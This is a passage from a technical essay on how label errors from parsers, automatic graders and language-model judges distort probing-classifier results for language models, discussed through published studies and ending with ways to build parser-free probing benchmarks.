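Researchers often compare probe scores across a language model's layers to find where it represents a property. *MoLEx*, which does this for RoBERTa, takes better classifier performance as a sign that a layer is more likely to encode the property. This is sensible at low scores, but encoding the property better can't raise a score above the accuracy of the labels unless the probe also copies some of the labels' errors.

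Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, ran all ten tasks on each of BERT's twelve layers. They represented each sentence by the vector of a special token that BERT places at the start of its input. These are some of their scores on the parser-labelled tasks, in percent:

| Task | Label accuracy | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 12 | Highest score |
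|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeDepth | 84.0 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 40.1 | 34.7 | 41.3 (layer 6) |
| TopConst | 84.0 | 63.6 | 71.3 | 84.1 | 76.5 | 84.1 (layer 7) |
| Tense | 85.0 | 82.2 | 87.6 | 89.9 | 89.5 | 90.0 (layer 9) |
| SubjNum | 88.0 | 77.6 | 81.9 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.1 (layer 6) |
| ObjNum | 86.5 | 76.7 | 81.4 | 82.2 | 78.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) |

Probe scores on Tense exceed label accuracy from the second layer on. Scores on SubjNum and TopConst barely reach it, and those on ObjNum and TreeDepth never do. Jawahar and colleagues don't discuss label accuracy as a bound. They conclude that BERT has surface information in its lower layers, syntactic information in the middle and semantic information at the top.

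The scores support only part of this hierarchy. The suite classes Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum as semantic tasks, but SubjNum and ObjNum peak in the middle layers, alongside the syntactic tasks TreeDepth and TopConst. Tense stays between 89.5% and 90.0% from layer 5 to layer 12. A difference of 2 points in copying rate could cancel any lead within that range, so the peak at layer 9 isn't informative. The best evidence for semantic information in the top layers is SOMO, which reaches its highest score in the last layer and doesn't use parser labels.

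The evidence that the middle layers encode syntax depends heavily on the parser. BShift, the only syntactic task without parser labels, peaks at layer 9, the same layer as the semantic task CoordInv. The evidence therefore comes mainly from TreeDepth and TopConst.

Copied errors alone probably did not create the TopConst peak. The score rises by 12.8 points between layers 4 and 7. Because only about 16% of the labels are wrong, copying alone could explain this rise only if the copying rate went up by 80 points in three layers, which is hard to believe. The later fall of 7.6 points would require the rate to drop by 48 points, which also seems unlikely. The top of the tree is probably easiest to read from the middle layers, although the exact peak is uncertain because layers 7 and 8 differ by only 0.1 points.

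Jawahar and colleagues also report a test that doesn't use the suite's labels. They masked a verb and trained a classifier to predict whether it should be singular or plural. When nouns of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the classifier did best with layers 8 and 9. This agrees reasonably well with the TopConst result.

Copied errors are even less likely to distort comparisons between trained and untrained layers. Training raised BERT's layer-9 score on Tense by 28 points, from 62% to 90%. Copied errors could account for that whole gain only if the trained model copied nearly all the wrong labels and the untrained one copied almost none.

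Parser errors can also make an encoder look worse by inflating the scores it is compared with. Jawahar and colleagues report that BERT beat previously published results on two tasks, BShift and CoordInv. On TopConst, BERT scored 84.1%. Of the 24 encoders in Conneau and colleagues' 2018 study, only the three trained on the Stanford parser's trees scored higher on that task. Anyone who compares BERT with the highest 2018 score is using a score that Conneau and colleagues considered an artifact.

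In another experiment by Jawahar and colleagues, the Stanford parser's mistakes probably worked against the conclusion. The researchers tried to reconstruct BERT's vectors by combining word vectors with information about each word's position, and they compared several ways of describing position, including the word's place in a Stanford parse. The parse trees gave the closest reconstruction in most layers. In layer 7, for example, the mean squared error was 0.0179 with parse trees, 0.0201 with left-to-right positions and 0.0237 with random trees. The target is BERT's own vector, not a label from the parser, so wrong trees should generally make the reconstruction worse.

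Parser errors do not affect later layer studies that avoid the parser-labelled tasks, such as *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*. In *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023) kept tree depth as a task but took their trees from Universal Dependencies, a collection of treebanks. They replaced words with others of the same part of speech and found that deeper layers represented syntax no more robustly than shallow ones.

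### What changes during training

A probe's score can also stay flat while the encoder improves. Suppose that early in the encoder's training, a probe on a two-class task matches 90% of the correct labels and copies 80% of the wrong ones. Later it matches 95% of the correct labels and copies 52% of the wrong ones. If 85% of the labels are correct, the score is about 88.5% both times, but true accuracy has risen from 79.5% to about 88%.

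Conneau and colleagues tracked their translation encoders after each pass through the training data. Most probing scores levelled off early, while translation quality continued to improve. On the parser-labelled tasks, this could mean that the encoders had stopped learning grammar, or that they were still learning it but the labels could no longer measure the improvement. Scores on SOMO, whose labels don't come from a parser, were also mostly flat. This supports the first explanation, but only weakly, because SOMO scores barely differ between trained and untrained encoders.

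Researchers also use the suite to study how fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, changes a language model. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT and probed them with BShift, SOMO and CoordInv. They don't discuss the human bound either, but they didn't need to consider parser errors, because none of these tasks takes its labels from a parse.

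The results of Mosbach and colleagues show that a change in score can be hard to interpret even when the labels are correct. After BERT was fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, its BShift score in the upper six layers rose by an average of 4.7 points when the probe used the vector of BERT's special first token. The gain was only 1.5 points when the probe used the average of all the tokens' vectors. They suggest that fine-tuning had partly changed where BERT gathers information about the sentence, and had not necessarily taught it more grammar.

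### Whether the property helps in applications

If encoders that score well on a probing task also do well in applications, that suggests, but doesn't prove, that the property is useful. Conneau and colleagues looked for such relationships across more than 40 sets of sentence vectors. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the encoders rank in the same order on two tasks and −1 if the order is reversed.

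WC correlated significantly and positively with every application. TopConst, SubjNum and ObjNum correlated negatively with several tests of sentence similarity and sentiment. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the similarity tests may be biased, or that grammar may matter little to similarity. For instance, two sentences that differ only in whether the object is singular or plural mean almost the same thing.

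Another explanation is that training Seq2Tree encoders on tree structure did little to make them preserve what words mean. They had the highest scores on the parser-labelled tasks but did very badly on similarity. On STSB, which tests how well predicted similarity matches people's ratings, Seq2Tree scored 36.1 with BiLSTM-max and 30.8 with Gated ConvNet, while simply averaging word vectors scored 70.2.

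The paper's tables give both kinds of score for the 24 encoders, so readers can recalculate the correlations with and without the three versions of Seq2Tree. SICK-R is another similarity test, and SST-2 involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

| Probing task and application | All 24 encoders | Without Seq2Tree |
|---|---|---|
| TopConst and STSB | −0.27 | +0.06 |
| SubjNum and STSB | −0.27 | +0.06 |
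| ObjNum and STSB | −0.26 | +0.07 |
| TopConst and SICK-R | −0.35 | −0.13 |
| TopConst and SST-2 | −0.33 | −0.04 |

Three of the 24 encoders account for all of the negative relationship with STSB and most of it with the other two tests. The NLI encoders help explain what remains on SICK-R, because they have some of the lowest TopConst scores and the highest SICK-R scores. With so few encoders, none of the correlations in the table is statistically significant, whereas the original analysis had more than 40 encoders and found significant correlations. Seq2Tree could therefore be a major cause of the published negative correlations, but the tables don't contain enough data to calculate its exact contribution.

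Seq2Tree's influence also does not prove that label errors caused the negative correlation. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the encoders, so if Seq2Tree still came first on correct labels, its contribution would not change. The correlation would then reflect one unusual kind of training that produces good scores on grammar and poor scores on similarity. But if correct labels put all three versions of Seq2Tree just behind the eight best translation encoders on TopConst, the correlation with STSB would be about 0.01 instead of −0.27.

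Correlations like these are unstable even when every label is correct. In the 2018 study, WC had the strongest positive correlations, and SentLen's were mostly negative. Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019), in *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, calculated the same kind of correlations from Perone and colleagues' published scores for eleven encoders. SentLen had the highest average correlation with applications, at 0.83, and WC the lowest, at 0.04. Parser errors can't explain the reversal, because the labels for both tasks can be computed exactly from the words. Eger and colleagues attribute such contradictions to the choice of encoders.

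*Vec2Sent* (2020) also found WC to be the least predictive of the ten tasks, with an average correlation of 0.23. A correlation between a parser-labelled task and an application can therefore support a claim about which properties are useful only if it holds across different sets of encoders and on corrected labels.

### When a model encodes a property it doesn't need

Even a perfectly accurate probe can't show that a model uses what it encodes. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with natural language inference. They selected 69,652 training pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help a model decide whether one sentence implied the other. They trained models on these pairs and, for comparison, on the same number of ordinary pairs.

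Probes predicted tense almost equally well after past-tense training and after ordinary training. For a recurrent encoder that averages its word vectors, the scores were 82.8% and 82.9%, respectively. The results were similar when Ravichander and colleagues held the number of the subject or object constant. The largest drop in any comparison was 2.6 points.

Most of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. In a separate experiment on the full training set, the same kind of encoder scored 82.5% on Tense with pretrained word vectors and 61.4% with random ones. A probe on a trained model may therefore detect information that the model got from its initial word vectors but never needed for its task.

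Parser errors are unlikely to have produced this result. The two models in each comparison share an architecture and initial word vectors, so their copying rates are probably similar and the difference between their scores should be about right. The errors do weaken the experiment, though. Ravichander and colleagues used the Stanford parser to select the training pairs, so some present-tense sentences must have ended up in the past-tense set, and tense was not perfectly constant. The models trained on that set did slightly better than the others on test pairs selected in the same way, which suggests that they had lost nothing useful.

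A footnote in the paper also shows how much parser labels depend on the details of the procedure. When Ravichander and colleagues applied their labelling procedure to the suite's sentences, it reproduced only 89.4% of the original labels for tense, 87.8% for subject number and 88.2% for object number. Their tense rule also accepted participles, but both procedures used the Stanford parser. Each task has two classes, so when the procedures disagree about a sentence that has a correct answer, one of them must be wrong.

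## When the labels come from language models or automatic graders

Many current probes predict whether a language model's answer is correct. A researcher asks the model questions, records its activations (the vectors it computes while answering) and trains a probe to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often call a fluent but false answer a hallucination. Training takes thousands of labelled answers, and three kinds of program commonly supply the labels:

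- a text-matching metric, which measures how many words the answer shares with a reference answer;
- an automatic grader, which extracts the final answer and checks it against the reference;
- a judge, which is another language model with instructions to decide whether the answer is right.

As with parser labels, a probe that repeats the labeller's mistake gets credit for it. But label accuracy can now differ between models, because each model writes its own answers, whereas the 2018 suite used the same labelled sentences for every encoder. An answer's correctness is also easier to check than a parse. When a question has a definite answer, a researcher who notices a grading mistake can often write a rule that corrects it throughout the dataset.

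### Grading errors in a study of failed reasoning

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) made such a correction in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, released in October. They ran the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen3 on 35,854 hard mathematics problems, with at least four attempts at each. They then restarted the model from many points in each failed attempt to see whether it could still reach the right answer. In a "capability gap", it almost never could, even from the beginning. In a "near miss", it still could at every point they tested. In the remaining failures, a single step partway through left the model unable to reach the right answer.

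Their main probe used the model's activations to estimate the probability that the final answer was correct. A failure counted as missed if the estimate was 50% or higher. For the larger model, the probe missed 79.7% of capability gaps, 81.5% of single-step failures and 46.6% of near misses.

The grader had marked some correct answers wrong. For example, it rejected "true" when the reference was "yes", and it rejected correct answers to true-or-false questions when the reference was a letter. Correcting these labels lowered the miss rate for capability gaps from 0.797 to 0.779 and the rate for single-step failures from 0.815 to 0.800. The probe's AUROC, which is the probability that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, rose by at most 0.004 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

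The probe missed capability gaps 33 points more often than near misses, and a change of 1.8 points is far too small for these grading errors to account for that difference. Nobody could have known this from the original scores, which would have looked the same if the errors had caused the difference.

The fall in the miss rate also suggests that the probe mostly did not copy the grader's errors, although it had trained on the faulty labels. If the correction only removed mislabelled attempts from the capability-gap group, the old miss rate of 0.797 is an average over the attempts that stayed, with a miss rate of 0.779, and the attempts that were removed. The probe must then have rated more than 79.7% of the removed attempts as correct. Those attempts were correct, so it copied the grader's error on fewer than about 20% of them. This limit is rough because correcting the grader can also move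 attempts from one group to another.

The grader also marked answers wrong when it couldn't parse them. These included 2,853 capability gaps and single-step failures for the smaller model and 2,994 for the larger one. When Subhnil and colleagues removed these answers, the probe still missed capability gaps and single-step failures more often than it missed near misses.

The grading errors affected another result in the same study more. Subhnil and colleagues trained a classifier on a sparse representation of the model's activations to separate problems with capability gaps from problems with single-step failures. They decided in advance that the classifier had to score at least 0.05 AUROC higher than the best baseline that did not use activations.

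| Model | Problems included | Classifier | Best baseline | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | All | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0.049 |
| 4B | Without suspect labels | 0.643 | 0.578 | 0.065 |
| 8B | All | 0.721 | 0.666 | 0.055 |
| 8B | Without suspect labels | 0.700 | 0.617 | 0.083 |

Removing the suspect labels changed the smaller model's result from a narrow failure to a pass. The baselines' scores fell more than the classifier's, possibly because some baselines could see the question text and had learned which questions the grader gets wrong. If so, copying the grader's errors had inflated the baselines' scores, as it can a probe's, and hidden part of the classifier's lead. Subhnil and colleagues give another explanation that fits equally well: the question text identifies some real capability gaps, and the removal took those out too. For the smaller model, they also removed problems for a reason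 unrelated to grading.

Parsing failures can be the main source of error in automatic labels. For *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models judge their own abilities, one author checked 420 labels without seeing the automatic scores. The author disagreed with 42, and 40 of those disagreements came from failures to extract or parse a response. Of the 40, 35 were in one experiment, so repairing a single extraction rule might fix most of them.

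Researchers handle unreadable output in different ways. *HIVE* (Zhao, Yu and Zhao, 2026) labels an answer incorrect if the judge's verdict isn't valid JSON, a structured text format. *CHORD* (2026), another hallucination detector, keeps only answers whose verdicts the program could parse. If failures count as incorrect, a probe can raise its score by learning what makes a verdict unreadable. Dropping them avoids this, but the score then covers only answers with readable verdicts.

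### When labels and detectors both respond to length

ROUGE-L compares two texts by the longest series of words they share in the same order. Its F1 version combines the fraction of the reference that the answer covers with the fraction of the answer that matches the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1. "The capital of France is the city of Paris" is just as correct, but only one of its nine words matches, so it scores 0.2 and counts as a hallucination under a common threshold of 0.3.

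A detector can also penalize long answers without being trained on ROUGE labels. One simple detector multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to each word and treats a low product as a sign of error. If every word has a probability of 0.9, the one-word answer gets 0.9 and the nine-word answer gets about 0.39, so the detector rates the long answer as more suspicious. This is an example of the shared-cue route, because the detector's score and the ROUGE label both depend on length.

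Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured how much the choice of labels matters. They generated answers to about 11,600 questions from three datasets with each of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They then scored six detectors twice, against ROUGE-L labels and against labels from GPT-4o mini acting as a judge. None of the detectors had trained on labels, which rules out the probe route. These are the AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, with each detector's correlation with answer length for the same model:

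| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge labels | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.80 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.89 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | −0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.63 |
| LN-entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | −0.75 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | 0.31 |

Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of repeated answers vary, moves from fourth place to first. Janiak and colleagues report a 45.9% drop for perplexity, but they divide by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is about 31%.

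The two detectors most strongly tied to length, eRank and Eigenscore, fall by more than 0.2, as the shared-cue explanation predicts. But perplexity falls the most, and it correlates negatively with length, so length can't fully explain the drops. The effect also depends on the model. With Mistral, 17 of the 18 combinations of detector and dataset scored lower against the judge's labels, compared with 11 of 18 with Llama.

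Three people assessed 200 of Mistral's answers to see which labels were better. They found that 73.6% of the answers the judge labeled as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 40.1% of those ROUGE labeled as hallucinations. Janiak and colleagues had deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the figures are good evidence that the judge was better, but they aren't estimates of label accuracy for the whole dataset.

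*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compares eight ways of estimating a model's uncertainty under seven ways of labelling its answers, across four models and four datasets. The ranking of the uncertainty measures changed with the labels. Answer length was competitive as an uncertainty measure under word-matching and text-similarity labels, but came last under labels from language-model judges. The judges' labels also agreed best with those of four people who each assessed the same 450 answers.

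Some of the uncertainty measures were probes, which Santilli and colleagues trained on either a judge's labels or ROUGE labels. The relative performance of the probes varied "dramatically" with the labels used for testing. A probe can learn a labeller's errors in training, and it can also rely on the same cue as the labeller, so both effects could have contributed.

Santilli and colleagues also derive how label errors affect AUROC. Let *p* be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and *q* the share labelled incorrect that really are incorrect. If the label errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, their formula simplifies to

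measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(*p* + *q* − 1)

With *p* and *q* both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74, and a perfect detector scores 0.90. Every detector's AUROC shrinks toward 0.5 by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same as long as *p* + *q* is greater than 1. When the label errors do depend on something a detector responds to, scores can shift up or down by different amounts, which can change the ranking.

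The formula also gives a limit to compare a detector's score with, as label accuracy does for a probe. If a detector's errors are unrelated to the label errors, it cannot score above (*p* + *q*)/2. A detector that exceeds this limit must be matching some of the label errors, provided a hand check has given reliable values for *p* and *q*.

Janiak and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to be longer even by the judge's labels, so removing everything related to length from a detector would discard some real information. Against those labels, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, not far below semantic entropy at 0.773 and 0.732.

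### How accurate are a judge's labels?

Janiak et al. and Santilli et al. both prefer judges to word matching, but a judge's errors depend heavily on its instructions. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri et al. (2026) collected human labels for 900 answers from three models and compared them with those of seven judges. One prompt asked in effect whether the reference supported everything in the answer. Another asked whether the answer was factually correct, and told the judge not to penalise true details missing from the reference. The table covers the 300 answers from Mistral-7B, and its last column is calculated from the paper's error counts.

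| Judge | Prompt | Correct answers marked as hallucinations | Hallucinations missed | Labels matching the human's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Support | 144 | 0 | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | Correctness | 40 | 17 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Support | 28 | 18 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Correctness | 24 | 20 | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | Support | 65 | 43 | 64% |
| Llama-3-8B | Correctness | 2 | 117 | 60% |

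Changing the prompt raised GPT-5.4's agreement with the human by 29 points and hardly affected Claude Opus 4.7's. Llama-3-8B's overall agreement also changed little, but its errors switched almost entirely from false alarms to misses. Label accuracy alone would not show this switch, but probes trained on the two sets of labels could learn quite different things.

The human labels come from one annotator and contain some errors too. A second person independently labelled 300 answers, and the two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. That agreement is better than any judge achieved with any prompt, but well short of perfect.

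When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra detail from answers, the share of correct answers marked as hallucinations under the support prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. A probe could match many of these wrong labels by detecting whether an answer elaborates, which is closely related to its length. A judge with the wrong instructions can therefore produce labels with the same length bias that made ROUGE unreliable.

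A language model judge is harder to characterise than a parser, whose errors stay the same from one run to the next. The judge's errors depend on the prompt, on the model being judged and sometimes on updates by the company that runs the judge. A hand check is therefore valid only for the prompt, model and judge version that the researchers tested.

Several 2026 papers on detecting hallucinations or reading information from activations report such checks:

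- *HALP* (2026) probes models that answer questions about images. GPT-4's labels matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 examples.
- Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, train a detector on activations from whole answers. Labels from GPT-5 mini matched human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 items from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.
- In *HIVE*, a hand audit of 120 labels found 92.5% correct on whether the answer was a hallucination, but only 78.3% correct on what kind.
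- *FACTUM* (2026), which detects false citations, reports a mean kappa of 0.68 between its judge and human assessors on 100 judgments.

If 97% of the labels are correct, reproducing the labeling errors can inflate a probe's plain accuracy score by at most 3 points. At 92.5%, the limit is 7.5 points. The real limits are less certain because the samples are small. For *HIVE*, the 95% interval for label accuracy runs from about 86% to 97%. The kappa in *FACTUM* can't be converted into label accuracy without knowing how common each label is.

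Fujikawa and Sato's sample is much larger, but their four short-answer benchmarks use other question sets, and a judge may do better or worse on those. Agreement also depends on the property being judged. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), human labels matched the judge's on all 200 examples when distinguishing refusals from hallucinations, but agreement was 86.7% on whether a false answer was plausible.

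Researchers can use a hand check to improve the judge, but they then need new examples to measure the improvement. For *PRISM* (2026), which recovers a model's instructions from its activations, the judge's kappa on hallucinations was 0.441. After the researchers revised the judge's prompt, kappa rose to 0.705, apparently on the same human labels, so some of the gain may come from fitting the prompt to those examples.

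*HIVE*'s judge and detector also start from the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Santilli and colleagues warn that this kind of overlap can make the detector's errors correlate with the labels' errors. Zhao and colleagues partly control for this by training a text-only detector from the same model on the same labels. Adding the activations raised AUROC by 1.73 to 4.60 points. The shared model can inflate both detectors' scores, so this difference is more trustworthy than either score alone, provided the activations didn't also help the detector predict the judge's mistakes.

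### Judges that score their own students

The model under test can also pick up a judge's habits. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write responses to the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of responses. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned models in pairs on two benchmarks with 500 and 805 questions.

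A crossed design like this could separate better grammar from copied parser errors in a case like Seq2Tree. Both teachers judge each student. Suppose a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other student's teacher does. Its average is 50%, so its win rate under its own teacher is 20% higher than its average. The preference leakage score is the mean of this excess for the two students.

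| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A student that was better overall would do well under both judges, so general quality can't explain the high scores. The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama don't prove that those judges are unbiased, since the measure can't detect a preference they share.

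Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the teacher, using GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students. The score was 23.6% when the judge and teacher were the same model, 8.9% when they came from the same series and 2.8% when they came from different series of the same family. The score also fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the students were trained on the teacher's preferences between pairs of responses instead of being fine-tuned on its responses.

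The bias seems to depend partly on style. In a separate test, rewriting the responses to remove their style reduced the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing, but a small classifier identified which of three students had written a response 82.4% of the time.

This is closest to the encoder route, because the student learns habits from the same source that later scores it, as Seq2Tree did from the Stanford parser. But the experiment involves no probe, and the judges' preferences often can't be checked against a correct answer. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. A probe for factual correctness should therefore be less exposed to leakage than a probe for helpfulness or writing quality, even when the probed model has trained on the judge's output.

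## Building a probing benchmark that does not reward parser errors

A benchmark can't reward parser errors if its scoring labels don't come from a parser. Someone building one has four main options: take sentences from a treebank, generate sentences from a known structure, keep only sentences on which several parsers agree, or train probes on parser labels and score them on gold labels. Which option is practical depends largely on how many labels a probe needs.

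### How much training data a probe needs

Conneau and colleagues used a parser because they wanted 100,000 training sentences per task. In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) tested whether changing the training size or the classifier changes encoders' relative scores. They trained four kinds of classifier on vectors from seven encoders, with six training sizes from 2,000 to 100,000 sentences, on nine English tasks.

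The rank correlation between scores at two training sizes averaged about 0.8 when the classifier was logistic regression, a small neural network or a random forest (which combines many decision trees). It was only about 0.5 for the least similar pair of sizes. Changing the classifier could matter even more. Scores from logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.79 with those from the neural network, but only 0.20 with those from Naive Bayes. Two researchers can therefore probe the same encoders for the same property and rank them differently because they chose different classifiers or training sizes.

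Results at 2,000 and 100,000 sentences were the least similar to those at other sizes. Logistic regression with 10,000 sentences came closest to the ranking that most settings supported, followed closely by the neural network with 10,000 to 30,000 sentences. Eger and colleagues warn that their region of stability is not a "region of truth", because most settings could agree on a wrong ranking. Their correlations also use only seven encoders, which is a small sample. Several of the English tasks had labels from a parser, so the unusual results at 100,000 sentences could partly reflect probes learning the parser's errors, which the study doesn't examine.

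Even so, the study weakens the main argument for parser labels. A treebank can often supply 10,000 labelled sentences, and if that is enough for a stable ranking, many benchmarks don't need a parser. The argument still holds for testing whether an encoder stores a property in a form that only a large neural probe can read.

### Taking sentences from a treebank

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia et al., 2019) introduced edge probing and built most of its tasks from existing human annotation. Parts of speech, constituents, named entities and two other kinds of label came from OntoNotes, and dependencies came from the English Web Treebank. In the constituent task, the probe has to predict the label "verb phrase" for "is a global brand" in the sentence "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand". It receives only the vectors for those four words, so anything it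 learns about the rest of the sentence must come from the encoder.

Probing words and phrases instead of whole sentences gets many more labels out of a treebank. The OntoNotes training set has about 116,000 sentences but 1.9 million labelled constituents, and the English Web Treebank has 13,000 training sentences but 204,000 labelled dependencies. On constituents, a probe on the language model BERT-large had an F1 of 87.0, compared with 69.0 for a probe on BERT's input vectors, which don't depend on the surrounding words. People supplied the labels, so the BERT-large probe can't have gained those 18 points by copying a parser's mistakes, except where annotators left such mistakes in the treebank.

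A task like TopConst has only one label per sentence, so a rare class has few examples. If a construction occurs in 0.5% of sentences, the training set of the English Web Treebank contains about 65 examples of it. The benchmark's builder would have to drop that class, merge it with another or accept unequal classes.

Genre is another limitation. Most of the treebank text that Tenney and colleagues used is news or web writing, but one of their encoders, GPT, was trained on novels. To see whether this put GPT at a disadvantage, they trained a copy of it on a mostly news dataset. The copy's F1 was only 0.15 points higher on average, so the mismatch seems to have mattered little here. But the probing sentences stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show whether an encoder that handles the grammar of news also handles the grammar of fiction.

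Treebanks and language models split text differently, so transferring labels from one to the other can also introduce errors. For example, OntoNotes divides "don't" into "do" and "n't", and a model might divide "pineapples" into two pieces. Tenney and colleagues matched the two versions character by character to move each label to the right pieces. A mistake at this step would attach a correct label to the wrong vectors, so it's worth checking a sample by hand.

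Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, used treebanks to probe for whole trees in 13 languages. They trained and tested a probe on the standard divisions of 13 treebanks from Universal Dependencies, with vectors from a multilingual version of BERT. The probe consists of two matrices. The first, *B*, maps the vector **h** of each word into a smaller space in which the distance between two words should equal the number of links between them in the treebank's tree. For a sentence of *N* words, training minimises

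(1/*N*²) Σ | *d*(*i*, *j*) − ‖*B***h**ᵢ − *B***h**ⱼ‖ |

where *d*(*i*, *j*) is the number of links and the sum covers all pairs of words. The second matrix predicts each word's grammatical relation, such as subject or object, to the word that governs it. To build a tree, the probe starts with the word most likely to be the root. It then repeatedly finds the unattached word closest to any word already in the tree and attaches it there.

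The probe had a mean labelled attachment score of 60, compared with 88 for a full neural parser trained on the same treebanks. The probe has about 127,000 trainable parameters and the parser has 183 million. The scores are comparable because the reference trees are independent of both systems. If the parser had supplied the reference trees, it would have scored 100 by definition.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also trained each system on one language and tested it on the others. They estimate that the probe's scores on a new language will correctly predict, 94% of the time, which of two treebanks is better for training the full parser.

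Treebanks are still a common choice. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, a 2024 study of how language models read ambiguous sentences, trained parsing probes for a small version of Pythia on Wall Street Journal sentences from the Penn Treebank. It tested the probes on a separate part of the treebank, then used them on constructed sentences that first suggest one reading and then require another. The treebank test confirms that the probes work on news, but the constructed sentences are quite different.

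Gold labels may still be biased toward a parser. Berzak and colleagues found that annotators who correct a parser's draft tend to leave some of its mistakes in place. Benchmark builders should find out which parser, if any, produced the first draft of the treebank, and be cautious about high scores for encoders trained on that parser's output. Even a treebank made by correcting a parser's draft should contain far fewer parser errors than uncorrected output.

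### Generating sentences from a known structure

A builder can also start with the structure and generate the sentence from it, so that nobody has to work out the label afterwards. Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, wrote a program that does this. Its input is a description of an event, which might look like this in simplified form:

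```
help (past, passive, negated)
  agent:   professor
  patient: student
           relative clause: sleep (present, progressive)
```

Fixed grammatical rules turn this into "The student who is sleeping was not helped by the professor". The description already specifies that the professor, not the student, is the agent of "help", and that "help" is negated but "sleep" is not. The program can express the same event in the active voice or inside a relative clause, so a probe can't find the agent by choosing the first noun.

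Ettinger and colleagues trained probes to decide whether a given noun was the agent of a given verb and, in a separate task, whether a given verb was negated. Each task had 4,000 training items and 1,000 test items. For the first task, they kept some noun–verb pairs out of the training set so that a probe couldn't succeed by memorising that "professor" is the agent of "help". For the second, they put adverbs between "not" and the verb and reserved some of the adverbs for the test set.

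Averaged word vectors discard word order, so they should do no better than guessing on either task. They scored 51.3% on agents and 50.9% on negation, far below their score on Tense in the 2018 suite. Testing them doesn't depend on any parser, so it's a good check for any task that should require word order.

Four trained encoders scored very differently on the two tasks. On the agent task, the best encoder scored only 63.7%, and InferSent was at chance with 50.1%. On negation, three of the four scored between 96.6% and 99.0%. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that these three simply link "not" to the next verb. That rule works on the generated sentences, where only adverbs come between the two, but it would fail on "The student did not, as the professor claimed, sleep". So even with correct labels, a high score doesn't guarantee that an encoder has captured what the task is meant to test.

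The main drawback of generated sentences is their limited variety. To keep them plausible, Ettinger and colleagues used only 14 nouns and verbs, with all the nouns referring to people, and allowed at most one relative clause per sentence. They argue that word choice matters little when the task is about structure, which is reasonable for finding agents. It would be a poor assumption for Tense, where the difficulty often comes from particular verbs such as "put" and "cut". If a generator left out such verbs, its labels would all be correct, but the task would be easier.

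A generated sentence can also be ambiguous, so that its label is correct only for the intended reading. If a generator produces "The doctor followed the lawyer with the umbrella", its input specifies who has the umbrella, but a reader can't tell from the sentence. A benchmark builder has to exclude such structures or accept more than one answer. Ettinger and colleagues inspected large samples of their output by hand to confirm that the sentences were grammatical and had the intended form.

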